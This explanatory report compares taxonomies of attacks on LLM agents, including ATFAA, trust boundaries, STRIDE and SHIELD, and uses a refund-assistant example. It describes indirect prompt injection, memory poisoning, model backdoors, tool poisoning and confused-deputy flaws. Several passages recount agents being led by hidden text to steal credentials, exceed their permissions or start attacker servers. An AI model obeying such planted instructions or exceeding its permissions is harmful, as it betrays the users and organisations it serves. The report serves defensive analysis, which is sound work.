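# Taxonomies of attacks on LLM agents: reasoning faults, execution faults and trust boundaries

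## How agents work and where their trust boundaries lie

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, plans steps towards a goal, calls software tools to carry them out, reads the results and often keeps a memory from one task to the next. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and work through email. An attacker can misuse an agent in roughly two ways, by corrupting the information it relies on and the plans it makes, or by exploiting what its tools and permissions allow. Since 2025 researchers, security bodies and vendors have published many taxonomies of these attacks, which disagree about where to draw the lines between classes. To understand these disagreements, readers need to know how an agent runs and where untrusted material enters it.

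### The agent loop

For example, a company that sells kitchen goods might run an assistant to handle refunds, with the goal of settling requests according to company policy. A customer writes that a kettle bought three weeks ago has stopped working. Before the model produces anything, the software around it assembles a context: the company's standing instructions, the customer's message, descriptions of the available tools, and any notes from earlier conversations. From this the model writes a plan (find the policy, find the order, compare the dates) and then its first tool call, a search of the company's policy documents. The search returns a passage that allows refunds within 30 days. The software adds that passage to the context as an observation and runs the model again. A second call fetches the order, which is 21 days old and worth 40 dollars. A third refunds the 40 dollars through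 the payment system. Finally, the assistant saves a note about the refund to its memory for the next time this customer writes.

The model emits text, and ordinary software parses that text as a call and runs it, so the model never moves money directly. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security and the engineering around it, describes the same path in general terms. A planner interprets the user's intent together with retrieved content, memory, tool descriptions and earlier results, and proposes actions. The system may or may not check those actions before it dispatches them, and the outputs feed the next round of planning. Because the sequence of steps does not exist until the agent runs, nobody can review it in advance. The agent has the authority to move company money, and the inputs that shape its actions include text from strangers.

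### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its whole context as a single sequence of tokens, which are fragments of words encoded as numbers. That sequence includes the company's instructions, the customer's complaint and the policy passage, and the model computes its next output from all of it. Developers use special markers to show where the company's instructions end and the customer's message begins, and train the model to give the company's instructions more weight. But this tendency is learned, and it can fail on text that training did not prepare the model for.

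Databases mostly solved a similar problem with parameterised queries. The database fixes the structure of a command before the customer's name arrives, so the name cannot become part of the command, whatever characters it contains. A language model has no such step, because it is given the policy passage so that the passage can influence what it does next. Designers who have achieved a firm separation have built it outside the model. For example, CaMeL, one of the defences in the review by Chen and colleagues, keeps trusted control apart from untrusted data and limits what each tool call may do.

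The best-known way to exploit this weakness is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read as it works. The attack traces back to Greshake and colleagues' *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), which demonstrated it on purpose-built applications and on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. They argued that once an application feeds a model arbitrary retrieved text and lets it call other services, an attacker can affect users remotely without ever interacting with the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, separate prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies. An injected refund breaks no safety policy, because issuing refunds is part of the assistant's everyday work, but the assistant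 issues it for the wrong person.

The missing line between instructions and data was still a weakness in the summer of 2026, though one prominent piece of evidence for this is more mixed than its headline suggests. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) gathers four pieces of research from about ten days in July. The problems they report do not all stem from that missing line, although Constantin describes them as one flaw seen from four sides.

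CybersecAsia's *Just a single malicious email can poison your AI agent's memory* describes an attack in which one email could lead a personal assistant to store a false fact about its user, hide the change, and rely on the false fact in later answers. Callahan's *MemGhost Attack Turns Agent Memory Into a Permanent Backdoor* reports that the attack had an 87.5% success rate and that every defence the researchers tested failed. The email was meant only as material for the agent to read, but it directed what the agent wrote to its own memory.

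In Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, the fault is instead a missing check in ordinary code, not a model misreading its input. The security firm Manifold Security found that the assistant starts any of nine built-in tasks, including reading the user's Gmail, when it detects a click, without checking that a person made it. Any other browser extension with access to the right page can forge the click in six lines of code. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the user still sees an approval box in the default mode, but that the task runs without one in "Act without asking" mode, and that there was no patch on July 14. An earlier fix had narrowed what outside callers could request but, as Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* points out, not who could make the request.

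The remaining two concern what an organisation installs. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) reports that the researcher Katie Paxton-Fear planted a backdoor in a freely downloadable model by training it on ten malicious examples, which made it run remote code, and that such poisoning costs under 100 dollars. Connectors are plug-ins that join an assistant to services such as Slack or Dropbox. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* followed 2,517 of them for six weeks and found that 931 changed their capabilities, permissions or other settings. Vendors rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, 283 connectors began adding their own instructions to the model's context, and 21 read-only connectors gained write access. The study involved no attacker, but it shows how much instruction-like text reaches agents after the organisation has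 finished its review.

Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a security vendor's digest, attributes Constantin's four cases to a different common cause, the "lethal trifecta". The programmer Simon Willison uses that phrase for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. The trifecta depends on how a system is built, whereas instruction-data confusion is a property of the model inside it. An agent can have instruction-data confusion without the trifecta, as the refund assistant would if it could pay money but not send messages.

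The same digest contains better evidence that the confusion persists. Researchers at Intezer showed that text one pixel high on a web page could make Kiro, Amazon's AI coding environment, rewrite its own configuration and start a server under the attacker's control. Amazon has since fixed that flaw. Priyadarshini (2026), in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers*, reported that attackers could trick four of the seven AI browsers tested into handing over personal data.

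### Weaknesses in belief and weaknesses in action

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use "vulnerability" for a weakness in a system's design, implementation, integration or operation, "threat" for a harmful event that the weakness makes possible, and "attack" for a deliberate act by an adversary. Impact is the resulting harm, which they combine with likelihood and exposure to get risk. For example, if the kitchen company lets its suppliers add pages to the policy store without review, that is a vulnerability. The threat is that the assistant pays refunds the real policy forbids. If a dishonest supplier uploads a page stating that customers may claim refunds for a full year, that is a retrieval poisoning attack, and the lost money is the impact.

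Many taxonomies mix these levels. Chen and colleagues list nine failure classes, including memory poisoning (something an attacker does), privilege escalation (something an attacker gains) and governance failure (weaknesses such as slow revocation of permissions). An incident can belong to all three because each describes a different part of it.

The main division in this subject is between cognitive and operational vulnerabilities. A cognitive vulnerability is a weakness in how the agent interprets its input, forms beliefs, reasons or plans. A "belief" here means anything recorded as true in the agent's context or memory that its plans rely on. An operational vulnerability is a weakness in how decisions become actions, through tools, permissions, code or budgets. ATFAA, a 2025 threat framework for agents, puts each kind in its own domain.

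The supplier's false page exploits both kinds of weakness. The assistant retrieves it, takes the one-year window as company policy and plans a refund for a ten-month-old food mixer that the supplier's accomplice bought. This weakness is cognitive. The operational weakness is that the refund tool pays whatever the model requests, without checking the request against the order date or any fixed limit. Repairing either weakness stops this attack. If the search returns only pages signed by the company's own staff, the assistant won't plan the refund. If the tool rejects refunds after 30 days, the payment fails even though the assistant has planned it.

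Reasoning faults and execution faults can also occur separately. If an assistant tells a customer the wrong refund window but takes no other action, the fault is only in its reasoning. A refund tool that pays twice when the network times out is faulty however well the model reasons. Many cases are harder to classify because they depend on both weaknesses, so the label depends on which one whoever is classifying them considers the main one.

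The false page states a rule, as policy pages usually do, and contains no instruction, so even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not block it. In that case, the assistant lacks a way to judge where the page came from.

### Seven trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where content, authority or state passes between parties or components that deserve different degrees of trust. A trust-boundary violation occurs when something crosses the boundary and receives more trust or authority than its source warrants. For example, a violation occurs when the assistant gives the supplier's page the same authority as a rule from the company's management. Every useful agent has several trust boundaries, so a boundary is not itself a weakness. The assistant, for instance, has to accept messages from customers.

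Chen and colleagues identify seven trust boundaries, which this report uses to compare taxonomies. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the refund assistant.

| Boundary | What crosses it | In the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User and agent | Intent, in natural language | The customer's message, which may be vague or dishonest |
| 2. Content and agent | Web pages, retrieved documents, tool outputs | The policy passage that the search returns |
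| 3. Planning and execution | Model output on its way to becoming an operation | The text of a refund call, just before it becomes a payment |
| 4. Agent and tool | Calls through a declared interface | A tool described as refunding orders, whose code will pay any sum |
| 5. Runtime and host | Access to files, network and credentials | The running program's access to the payment system's key |
| 6. Memory and future sessions | Stored state that the agent reads later | A note about this customer that affects next month's decision |
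| 7. Supply chain and organisation | Tools, plug-ins and servers from third parties | A courier company's parcel-tracking connector |

Agents increasingly access external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling them. MCP is relevant to boundary 4 because it defines the interface, and to boundary 7 because independent authors write and distribute the servers that provide the tools. A dishonest author can write a tool description that steers the agent (tool poisoning), so the same description may matter at both boundaries.

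An attack usually crosses several boundaries in sequence. The supplier's false page enters at boundary 2 and leads to a payment at boundary 3, and nothing stops it at boundary 4. If the assistant then saves the one-year window to memory, the false information also crosses boundary 6 and remains even after the page is deleted from the policy store. Chen and colleagues open with a coding agent whose user asks for a summary of bug reports. One report contains hidden instructions to read the user's cloud credentials, send them away and delete the project's history. Every step is a routine local action under the user's own privileges, and the logs show only legitimate-looking tool calls. An investigator has little to classify if the log records which tools ran but not whose text prompted them.

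None of the seven boundaries separates one agent from another, although abuse of delegation between agents is among the nine failure classes in the same review. A message from a second agent therefore has to count as content or as tool output. Chen and colleagues also count how often the literature studies each boundary. They find the one between content and agent in 17 of 50 papers and the one between agent and tool in 8, but other entries in that count, such as "Protocol-Tool" and "Org-Operator", are not among the seven. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) divides an AI browser and its surroundings into trust zones, one of them the external network. It treats every tool as a channel between zones and groups the resulting faults into four classes. This scheme is probably more useful for a browser, but the seven boundaries apply to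 both the refund assistant and the coding agent.

Trust boundaries are distinct from what the review calls capability surfaces, the resources an agent can affect, such as files, credentials or cloud accounts. A boundary is where control passes from one party to another. A tool call that crosses only one boundary may expose half a dozen surfaces.

### STRIDE and the confused deputy

Several agent taxonomies draw on STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote at Microsoft in 1999 and named after the initials of six types of threat. Spoofing is pretending to be someone else, as when a stranger writes to a refund assistant in a customer's name. Tampering is changing data or code without authorisation. Repudiation is denying an action that nobody can prove, which is easy if the assistant keeps no record of why it issued a refund. Information disclosure is revealing data to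 someone who should not see it, such as another customer's address. Denial of service is exhausting a resource, perhaps by sending the assistant into an endless loop of paid tool calls. Elevation of privilege is gaining powers one should not have.

STRIDE classifies attacks by the security property they break, and it works well where an attacker has to break in. It fits an agent's beliefs less well, because none of its six categories covers a system that accepts a false statement from a source entitled to make statements. If the supplier had no right to edit the policy store, the false page is tampering. If the company had given suppliers that right, nobody altered anything without permission, so the analyst has to look at the end of the attack chain and record an elevation of privilege, since a supplier has in effect set refund policy.

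The second idea, the confused deputy, comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user without that permission asked the compiler to write its debugging output to the file in that directory that held the billing records, and the compiler overwrote them. The compiler, the deputy in this case, used its own authority for a user who lacked it, because nothing in the request showed whose authority should apply.

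The refund assistant is a deputy in this sense because it can pay money and its customers cannot. Chen and colleagues use the term "confused deputy" for tool misuse, where an agent calls a tool in ways that exceed the tool's intended purpose. A 2026 case shows that the pattern can occur without a model misreading text. The Decoder describes a flaw that the security firm Zenity Labs found in OpenAI's Workspace Agents, in which one manipulated link created a new agent under an employee's account. The new agent inherited the employee's existing app permissions and skipped the approval steps for sensitive actions. Zenity compares the flaw with cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended. The usual remedy for a confused deputy is to attach authority to each request instead of to the program that handles it. A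 refund call would then carry the customer's entitlement, and the payment system would check that entitlement.

### What a classification is for and how to test it

People use attack taxonomies for three purposes. The first is checking coverage, since a list of classes shows a team which ones it has never tested or defended against. Chen and colleagues checked twelve defences against ten desirable properties and found that eleven controlled how agents use tools, while none explicitly protected the integrity of memory. Their search ended in March 2026, and by July at least two papers in Adversa AI's digest paired a memory attack with a defence against it, so researchers have started to fill that gap. The second purpose is comparison. People can establish that one agent is safer than another, or that one kind of attack is growing, only if they count the same things under the same name. The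 third is choosing defences. A class helps a defender most when one defence works against every attack in it. The refund example suggests this will often not be the case, since either signed documents or a stricter payment tool can stop the same attack.

The classes in a taxonomy should be mutually exclusive, so that each attack belongs to only one, and together they should cover every attack. Adding a class called "other" makes any scheme complete, but the size of that class is then worth checking. Exclusiveness is harder to achieve, and some writers deliberately reject it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang don't treat attack names as exclusive, because a single attack can arrive in a poisoned document, hide behind unusual characters, leak the system's instructions and then call a tool with too many privileges. For each attack, they instead record the stage of the system's life, the attacker's access,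 the mechanism, the security objective and the layer of defence. This describes an attack more faithfully, but the classes overlap, so their shares add up to more than 100% and can't be read as a simple tally.

Whether a scheme is exclusive on paper matters less than whether people apply it alike. The standard check is to have two coders classify the same attacks independently and then to compute Cohen's kappa, a measure that Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960. Raw agreement flatters a scheme, since two people who guess will sometimes match. Kappa corrects for this:

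κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two coders sort 100 attacks into cognitive and operational, agree on 80, and each label 70 cognitive. By chance, both would choose "cognitive" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and "operational" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so pₑ is 0.58 and kappa is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.41 to 0.60 indicate moderate agreement, as in this example.

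Kappa can be low even when coders rarely differ if nearly all cases fall into one class, because chance agreement is then high. In its ordinary form it also assumes one label per attack, so a scheme that allows several needs a separate kappa for each label or another statistic. A high kappa also doesn't show that a scheme is useful, since two coders could reach a kappa of 1 by sorting attacks by the first letter of their names.

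## ATFAA: five domains and nine threats

Narajala and Narayan published the Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents, or ATFAA, in April 2025. It groups nine threats, numbered T1 to T9, into five domains: cognitive architecture, temporal persistence, operational execution, trust boundaries and governance. Reasoning faults, execution faults and trust-boundary violations each have their own domain, but in practice they are separate less often than this layout suggests. Several threats begin in one domain and cause damage in another, and most attacks that cross a trust boundary are listed outside the trust boundaries domain.

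### How Narajala and Narayan built it

To find the threats, Narajala and Narayan coded published work on agent security, inferred from the design of agents which attacks should be possible, and consulted a panel of seven experts. They also consolidated two existing schemes: MAESTRO, a layered threat model from the Cloud Security Alliance, and an earlier version of *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. They leave systematic red teaming (attacking working systems to see which attacks succeed) and any test of their proposed defences to future work.

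The nine threats are therefore closer to informed hypotheses than to findings. Seven experts can judge whether a list matches their experience and whether it leaves out anything obvious. Their approval doesn't reveal how often an attack works, or whether two analysts would file the same incident under the same number. Nor does it help much that ATFAA and OWASP often agree, since one drew on the other. (Their numbering differs, which invites confusion: memory poisoning is T3 in ATFAA and T1 in OWASP's list.)

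*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), the only outside check on ATFAA's coverage, scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. ATFAA and its defences scored 62.2%, while the top framework, from OWASP, scored 65.3%. ATFAA did best on infrastructure and trust boundaries and worst on behaviour inside the model, even though its first domain is cognitive.

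The percentages overstate how well all 16 frameworks cover the threats. Nguyen and colleagues used a three-point scale that apparently runs from 1 to 3, judging by the averages they report, so a framework that ignored every threat would still score 33%. Their list of threats also began as about 1,700 candidates that a generative model proposed, so the scores measure overlap with that list and may not reflect the attacks that agents actually face.

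### The threats, one by one

| Threat | Domain | STRIDE type | Likelihood | Impact | Detection difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1. Reasoning path hijacking | Cognitive architecture | Tampering | High | Critical | Severe |
| T2. Objective function corruption and drift | Cognitive architecture | Tampering | Medium | Critical | High |
| T3. Knowledge and memory poisoning, belief loops | Temporal persistence | Tampering, information disclosure | High | Severe, possibly Critical | Extreme |
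| T4. Unauthorised action execution | Operational execution | Elevation of privilege | High | Critical | High |
| T5. Computational resource manipulation | Operational execution | Denial of service | High | Medium | Low |
| T6. Identity spoofing and trust exploitation | Trust boundary | Spoofing | High | Critical | High |
| T7. Human-agent trust manipulation | Trust boundary | Spoofing | Very High | Severe | Extreme |

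In T1, the attacker plants contradictions, slight biases or misleading facts in the material an agent reasons from. Each step still seems to follow from the last, but the agent reaches the conclusion the attacker wanted. In Narajala and Narayan's example, a document-processing agent receives contradictory financial criteria, approves transactions that break compliance rules, and writes justifications that would satisfy a casual reviewer.

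T2 changes the agent's goal. An attacker might manipulate the feedback that a security agent learns from, so that the agent prioritizes speed over verification and eventually treats suspicious logins as efficiency gains. This requires an agent that learns from feedback. If the model and its standing instructions stay fixed, as in the refund assistant, a changed goal can only be stored in the agent's memory, which makes T2 hard to distinguish from T3.

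T3 covers false information in a document collection or in the agent's stored memory. Its distinctive feature is the belief loop. Suppose an attacker plants a false exception to a security policy. The agent reads it, classifies an unauthorised login as legitimate, and logs that decision. Later it consults the log and finds a precedent that seems to confirm the false exception. In an OWASP scenario close to the kitchen company's, an attacker writes incorrect refund policies into memory that several customer service agents share, and the other agents then apply them.

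T4 covers agents that act or use tools beyond their intended permissions. An attacker may chain steps that are each allowed, for example by having a permitted retrieval function fetch sensitive data and a poorly isolated code tool send it out. An attacker may also exploit weak checks on a single tool. In another of Narajala and Narayan's examples, query language hidden in a document's metadata makes a classification agent run database queries.

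T5 covers inputs that exhaust an agent's processing time, memory or paid calls to other services. This may cause an outage, a large bill, or a fallback to cheaper and less secure ways of working. Narajala and Narayan give no worked example for T5, T6 or T7, but OWASP has scenarios that fit. In its scenario for T5, an attacker sends requests that each trigger many external calls, until the agent has used up its quota and legitimate users can't use it.

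T6 includes forged identities, stolen credentials, and agents that wrongly inherit a user's permissions. In a matching OWASP scenario, an attacker finds an agent's long-lived access token in badly configured cloud storage and uses it to move through the company's services as the agent until someone revokes it. T7 targets the person using the agent. For instance, a business assistant replaces a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and an employee who trusts the assistant makes the payment. The remaining domain, governance circumvention, contains T8 and T9, which cover attacks that overwhelm the people and systems overseeing an agent or obscure who was responsible for what.

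The STRIDE types closely match the domains. Tampering covers what goes into the agent's reasoning and memory, elevation of privilege and denial of service cover what the agent does, and spoofing covers trust. Spoofing fits T7 badly, because the assistant in the invoice case is what it appears to be and only its advice is false. Data theft is also hard to find under these labels. Information disclosure appears only once, as a secondary label for T3, although the T4 example of chained tools ends with sensitive data leaving the company.

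### The ratings

Narajala and Narayan define a scale for each of the three ratings. Likelihood runs from Low to High and reflects how much access and expertise an attacker needs. Impact is Medium, Severe or Critical. Detection difficulty runs from Low, where standard monitoring would probably catch the attack, to Extreme, where only specialised analysis could tell it from normal operation.

Two ratings fall outside these scales. T1 has a detection difficulty of "Severe", which is a grade of impact, and T7 has a likelihood of "Very High", which is above the top of the likelihood scale. The T1 rating is probably a slip, but it could mean High or Extreme, so readers can't tell whether hijacked reasoning is meant to be harder to detect than a corrupted goal. "Very High" may be deliberate emphasis. Sorting the threats by either column requires deciding what its unusual entry means.

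The other ratings do little to separate the threats. T2 and T9 have a Medium likelihood, and the other seven are rated higher. T4 and T6 have identical ratings on all three scales. A team with a limited budget learns mainly that T5 does less damage and is easier to detect than the rest, though later experiments cast doubt on how easy it is to detect.

### Where reasoning turns into action

T4 belongs to the operational domain, but Narajala and Narayan describe it as exploiting the interface between reasoning and action, so it involves both. The attack in the metadata example works only if the agent treats text in a document as something to act on and the database tool then accepts the query without checking it. The T1 example also involves both reasoning and action, since it begins with corrupted criteria and ends with approved transactions that the company's rules forbid. An investigator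 who knew only that an agent had done something it shouldn't have could not choose between T1 and T4.

One possible way to separate T1 from T4 is to ask whether the agent had permission for the action. If it did, and bad information led it to misuse that permission, the case is T1. If it exceeded its permissions, the case is T4. This works for an agent with tight limits, but many agents have loose ones. If the refund assistant pays out 5,000 dollars for a 40-dollar kettle, the payment is within the tool's technical limits but far outside what the company intended. Narajala and Narayan define T4 by intended permissions and list overly broad tool permissions among the weaknesses it exploits, so by their wording almost any T1 attack that ends in an action is also a T4 attack.

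The ATFAA paper acknowledges that threats interact, noting that poisoned memory or a spoofed identity could lead to an unauthorised action. Its examples don't include hijacked reasoning, though that is surely the most obvious route to such an action.

The same difficulty is greater for T5, because the causes Narajala and Narayan give for it include deeply nested chains of reasoning. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), they can produce long and repetitive reasoning even for a sum like 2 + 3, and attackers can provoke this deliberately. OWASP's list, which shares an ancestry with ATFAA's, includes an attack that drains an agent's resources by trapping it in endless self-analysis. ATFAA classes much the same attack as an execution threat, but OWASP files it under the manipulation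 of goals, with the reasoning threats, rather than under resource overload.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) illustrate the overlap with an experiment in *CODE*. For each question, they added one document containing a contradiction to the collection that a model searches before answering. The model repeatedly tried to reconcile the contradiction. They ran 200 questions from each of two datasets through five commercial models, and average reasoning-token use rose by a factor of 5.3 to 24.7. On one dataset, GPT-5.1 went from about 970 tokens per question to 5,160. Accuracy also rose for every model on both datasets, perhaps because the planted documents had to be closely related to the question to be found. All five models date from 2025, and the factors may be different for newer ones.

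This attack could plausibly fit three ATFAA threats. It puts contradictions into the agent's context, which is how Narajala and Narayan describe the method of T1. It also poisons a knowledge base, as in T3, and wastes computation, as in T5. A strict reader could rule out T1 and T3, since both definitions involve bad conclusions or decisions and the model's answers were no worse. But that classifies the attack by its effect, and ATFAA does not classify every threat that way. T3 depends on where the false information is stored, and T6 on whose identity the attacker uses.

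The experiment is also relevant to T5's Low rating for detection difficulty. A usage meter would show the extra tokens, but not that one document in a large collection had caused them. Neither the user's question nor the model's answer would look wrong.

### Why memory has its own domain

Narajala and Narayan put memory poisoning in a domain defined by time, separate from the cognitive and operational threats. The practical argument for this is that a false note can sit unused for weeks and mislead the agent long after the attacker has gone, so an investigator has to search much further back than usual. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), which deals with AI-assisted programming, says that current defences typically check a memory entry when the agent writes it but don't reassess it later, and recommends version history, expiry and rollback. These measures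 would not help against a misleading web page that an agent reads once and never stores, which is some reason to keep the two kinds of attack separate.

However, every attack has both a duration and a part of the agent that it corrupts, so domains based on one can overlap with domains based on the other. A false memory does harm because the agent treats it as true, so T3 is a cognitive threat by its mechanism. T2 includes goals that drift over many sessions, which depends on time as much as anything in T3 does. Narajala and Narayan name T2 and T3 together as threats with delayed effects, but they keep T2 in the cognitive domain. Poisoned documents also appear under both T1 and T3.

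ATFAA places memory poisoning outside its first domain, which matters most when counting attacks. An analyst who counts only first-domain attacks as cognitive would leave out every case of memory poisoning, and would report a lower share of cognitive attacks than one who counts every attack that makes the agent believe something false.

### Trust boundaries outside the trust-boundary domain

The trust-boundary domain covers little beyond identity and human trust. T6 concerns who is on the other side of a boundary and whose credentials a running agent may use. T7 concerns what the agent passes back to its user. This is a narrow selection compared with the seven boundaries that Chen and colleagues describe. Neither threat covers the boundary between outside content and the agent, where indirect prompt injection enters, although T1 and T3 attacks routinely cross it. T4 attacks cross the boundary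 between planning and execution, and often the one between agent and tool. T3 attacks also cross from memory into future sessions. ATFAA has no separate threat for the supply chain.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) presents an attack that falls into this gap. A malicious Model Context Protocol server leaves a tool's declared interface and final result intact. It changes only the text the agent reads, which steers the agent into a long, wordy series of tool calls. The attack is T5 by its effect. It also violates a trust boundary, because the agent trusts a stranger's server too much, but the T5 label doesn't show that.

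There is a reasonable argument for a narrow domain. Nearly every attack on an agent crosses some trust boundary, so a domain for all of them would include most of the list and distinguish very little. The other four domains would also handle identity and human trust badly. The problem is mostly the name, because a security team that counted its trust-boundary violations by adding up T6 and T7 would miss the supplier's false refund page and the coding agent that followed instructions in a bug report.

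Even the two threats inside the domain have less in common than their shared heading implies. In their list of ways agents enlarge the attack surface, Narajala and Narayan put T7 under trust boundaries and T6 under a separate entry about the blurred line between an agent's identity and its user's. In OWASP's version of the bank-details case under T7, the attack begins with an indirect prompt injection, so the agent is deceived before the employee is. A later taxonomy, *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), avoids the problem by recording boundaries as a separate attribute of each threat and allowing several labels.

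### The SHIELD defences

Narajala and Narayan pair ATFAA with six defensive strategies, whose initials spell SHIELD.

| Defence | What it involves | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Strict separation of tools, data sources and execution environments | T4, T5, T6 |
| Heuristic monitoring | A baseline of normal behaviour, with alerts for departures from it | T1, T2, T9 |
| Integrity verification | Hashes and signatures on code, models, memory and settings | T3, T6 |
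| Escalation control | Minimal, short-lived permissions and a check on each sensitive action | T4, T6 |
| Logging immutability | Records that nobody can alter afterwards | T9 |
| Decentralised oversight | Review by several independent people or systems | T7, T8 |

The mapping of threats to defences partly follows the domains. T1 and T2 share heuristic monitoring, T4 and T5 share segmentation, and no defence appears on both the cognitive and the operational side. If classes are meant to help defenders decide what to do, this supports the division. The trust-boundary domain fits the mapping much less well, because T6 and T7 have no defence in common. T6 has both of the defences listed for T4 (unauthorised actions), plus integrity verification, while T7 has the same single defence as T8 (attacks on human reviewers). Grouping the threats by defence would therefore put T6 with T4 and T7 with T8.

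The clean split between cognitive and operational is somewhat doubtful, however. The same two people drew up the domains and the mapping, and no experiment supports either. Some gaps in the mapping also seem inconsistent with the paper's own descriptions of the defences. Heuristic monitoring includes watching resource consumption, but its list omits T5. Integrity verification covers the agent's goals, but its list omits T2. Escalation control should also help with T1, since a separate compliance check on each approval would have stopped the transactions in the T1 example. Adding T5 to the list for heuristic monitoring and T1 to the list for escalation control would give the two sides shared defences and remove the split.

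Heuristic monitoring is the only defence listed for either cognitive threat, T1 or T2. Narajala and Narayan warn that it can require a lot of computing power and needs careful tuning to limit false alarms. The false alarms may be the bigger problem. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, cite work by Leong on detecting poisoned agents by their behaviour. The method was accurate in offline tests, but it almost always raised a false alarm when harmless use followed the same pattern as an attack. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists the other five SHIELD strategies but omits heuristic monitoring, so its summary includes no defence against T1 or T2.

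The only defence listed for T3 is integrity verification, but a hash or signature can show only whether a stored entry has changed since the system wrote it. Giovanny and colleagues tested such checks on stored conversation histories, and the checks caught all 126 alterations for every model they tried, with no false alarms. But each check protected only its own layer. A check on stored history can't catch a falsehood in a retrieved document; that requires a check on where the document came from. Attacks that split a false claim into harmless-looking fragments got past all the checks.

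The belief loop passes integrity verification for a similar reason. The agent itself writes the mistaken log entry, so its signature is valid. As *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* notes, tamper-evident formats can reveal that an entry has changed but not that its content is harmful. Integrity verification is suited to catching an intruder who edits the database directly, which is only one of the attacks T3 covers.

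*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) instead ties each memory's authority permanently to its origin. A claim from an untrusted web page then gains no authority when the agent summarises it and saves the summary. It can gain authority only through corroboration that an attacker can't fake by inventing extra sources. A machine-checked proof on a bounded model shows that this approach is sufficient, and that defences based on a memory's content or its chain of derivation are not. If memory poisoning is essentially untrusted content gaining authority, T3 is a trust-boundary violation, and its remedy is more like escalation control than hashing.

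## One scheme for reasoning faults and one for runtime code faults

ATFAA uses expert judgement to rate reasoning threats and execution threats on the same scales. Two narrower schemes each cover one of these kinds of threat and include measurements. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) classifies the ways manipulation can lead a model to reason badly. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies mistakes in the code that connects a model to a computer. Aydin had to run models thousands of times, whereas Zhang and colleagues could read source code, which affects what each scheme can prove.

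### Seven reasoning vulnerabilities

Security teams traditionally protect a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability (CIA). Aydin adds trust, meaning someone can validate what the model claims to know, and autonomy, meaning people keep using their own judgement when they work with the model. The case for adding them is that an attacker can corrupt a model's conclusions through inputs it is supposed to accept, even when every access control works properly.

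The seven vulnerability categories under these objectives, and the experiments behind them, come from Aydin's *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The last column shows how much a defensive instruction helped, from the worst to the best result across seven models.

| Category | What goes wrong | What Aydin measured | Mitigation rate (η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Authority hallucination | The model invents citations or credentials | Share of cited document identifiers that exist | 0.00 to 1.00 |
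| 2. Context poisoning | Biased material gradually shifts the model's position | Change in stance over ten turns | 0.06 to 0.84 |
| 3. Goal misalignment loops | The model meets neither of two conflicting goals | Deviation from a preset target | −2.71 to 0.93 |
| 4. Identity confusion | The model adopts a role or credentials it should not | A score for how it identifies itself | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| 5. Source interference | The model treats a false claim in its context as fact | Share of planted claims echoed in the reply | −1.35 to 0.00 |
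| 6. Cognitive-load overflow | Excess information buries what matters | Length, readability and density of useful actions | 0.32 to 0.76 |
| 7. Attention hijacking | Emotional framing changes the model's recommendation | Change in the frequency of emotional words | −0.70 to 0.96 |

Each category had three conditions. For source interference, the control prompt was neutral, and the attack prompt contained a false claim, for example that someone had proved a standard one-way cryptographic function reversible. The third condition added a short instruction before the attack prompt, reminding the model that basic facts of cryptography don't change with context. Aydin ran five topics under each condition 30 times on seven models, for 3,150 trials. The other categories bring the total to 12,180.

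The mitigation rate compares the failure rate under attack with and without the instruction:

η = 1 − (failure rate with the instruction) / (failure rate without it)

A value of 1 means the instruction eliminated the failure, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative value means it made the failure more frequent. GPT-4.1-nano echoed 56.7% of the planted claims without the instruction and 78.7% with it, so η is 1 − 78.7/56.7, or −0.39.

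The instructions almost eliminated identity confusion in every model but barely changed context poisoning, except in Qwen3. Source interference got worse in six of the seven models and stayed the same in Gemma 2. For conflicting goals, the result depended on both the model and the task. When the goals were a concise email and a detailed one, η was 0.93 for GPT-4.1-nano and −0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4. Aydin's headline figure for harm is a 135% increase in Mistral's source interference, but the detailed results include a worse case, a scenario about feedback in which the instruction made Kimi K2's deviation from its target 3.7 times as large.

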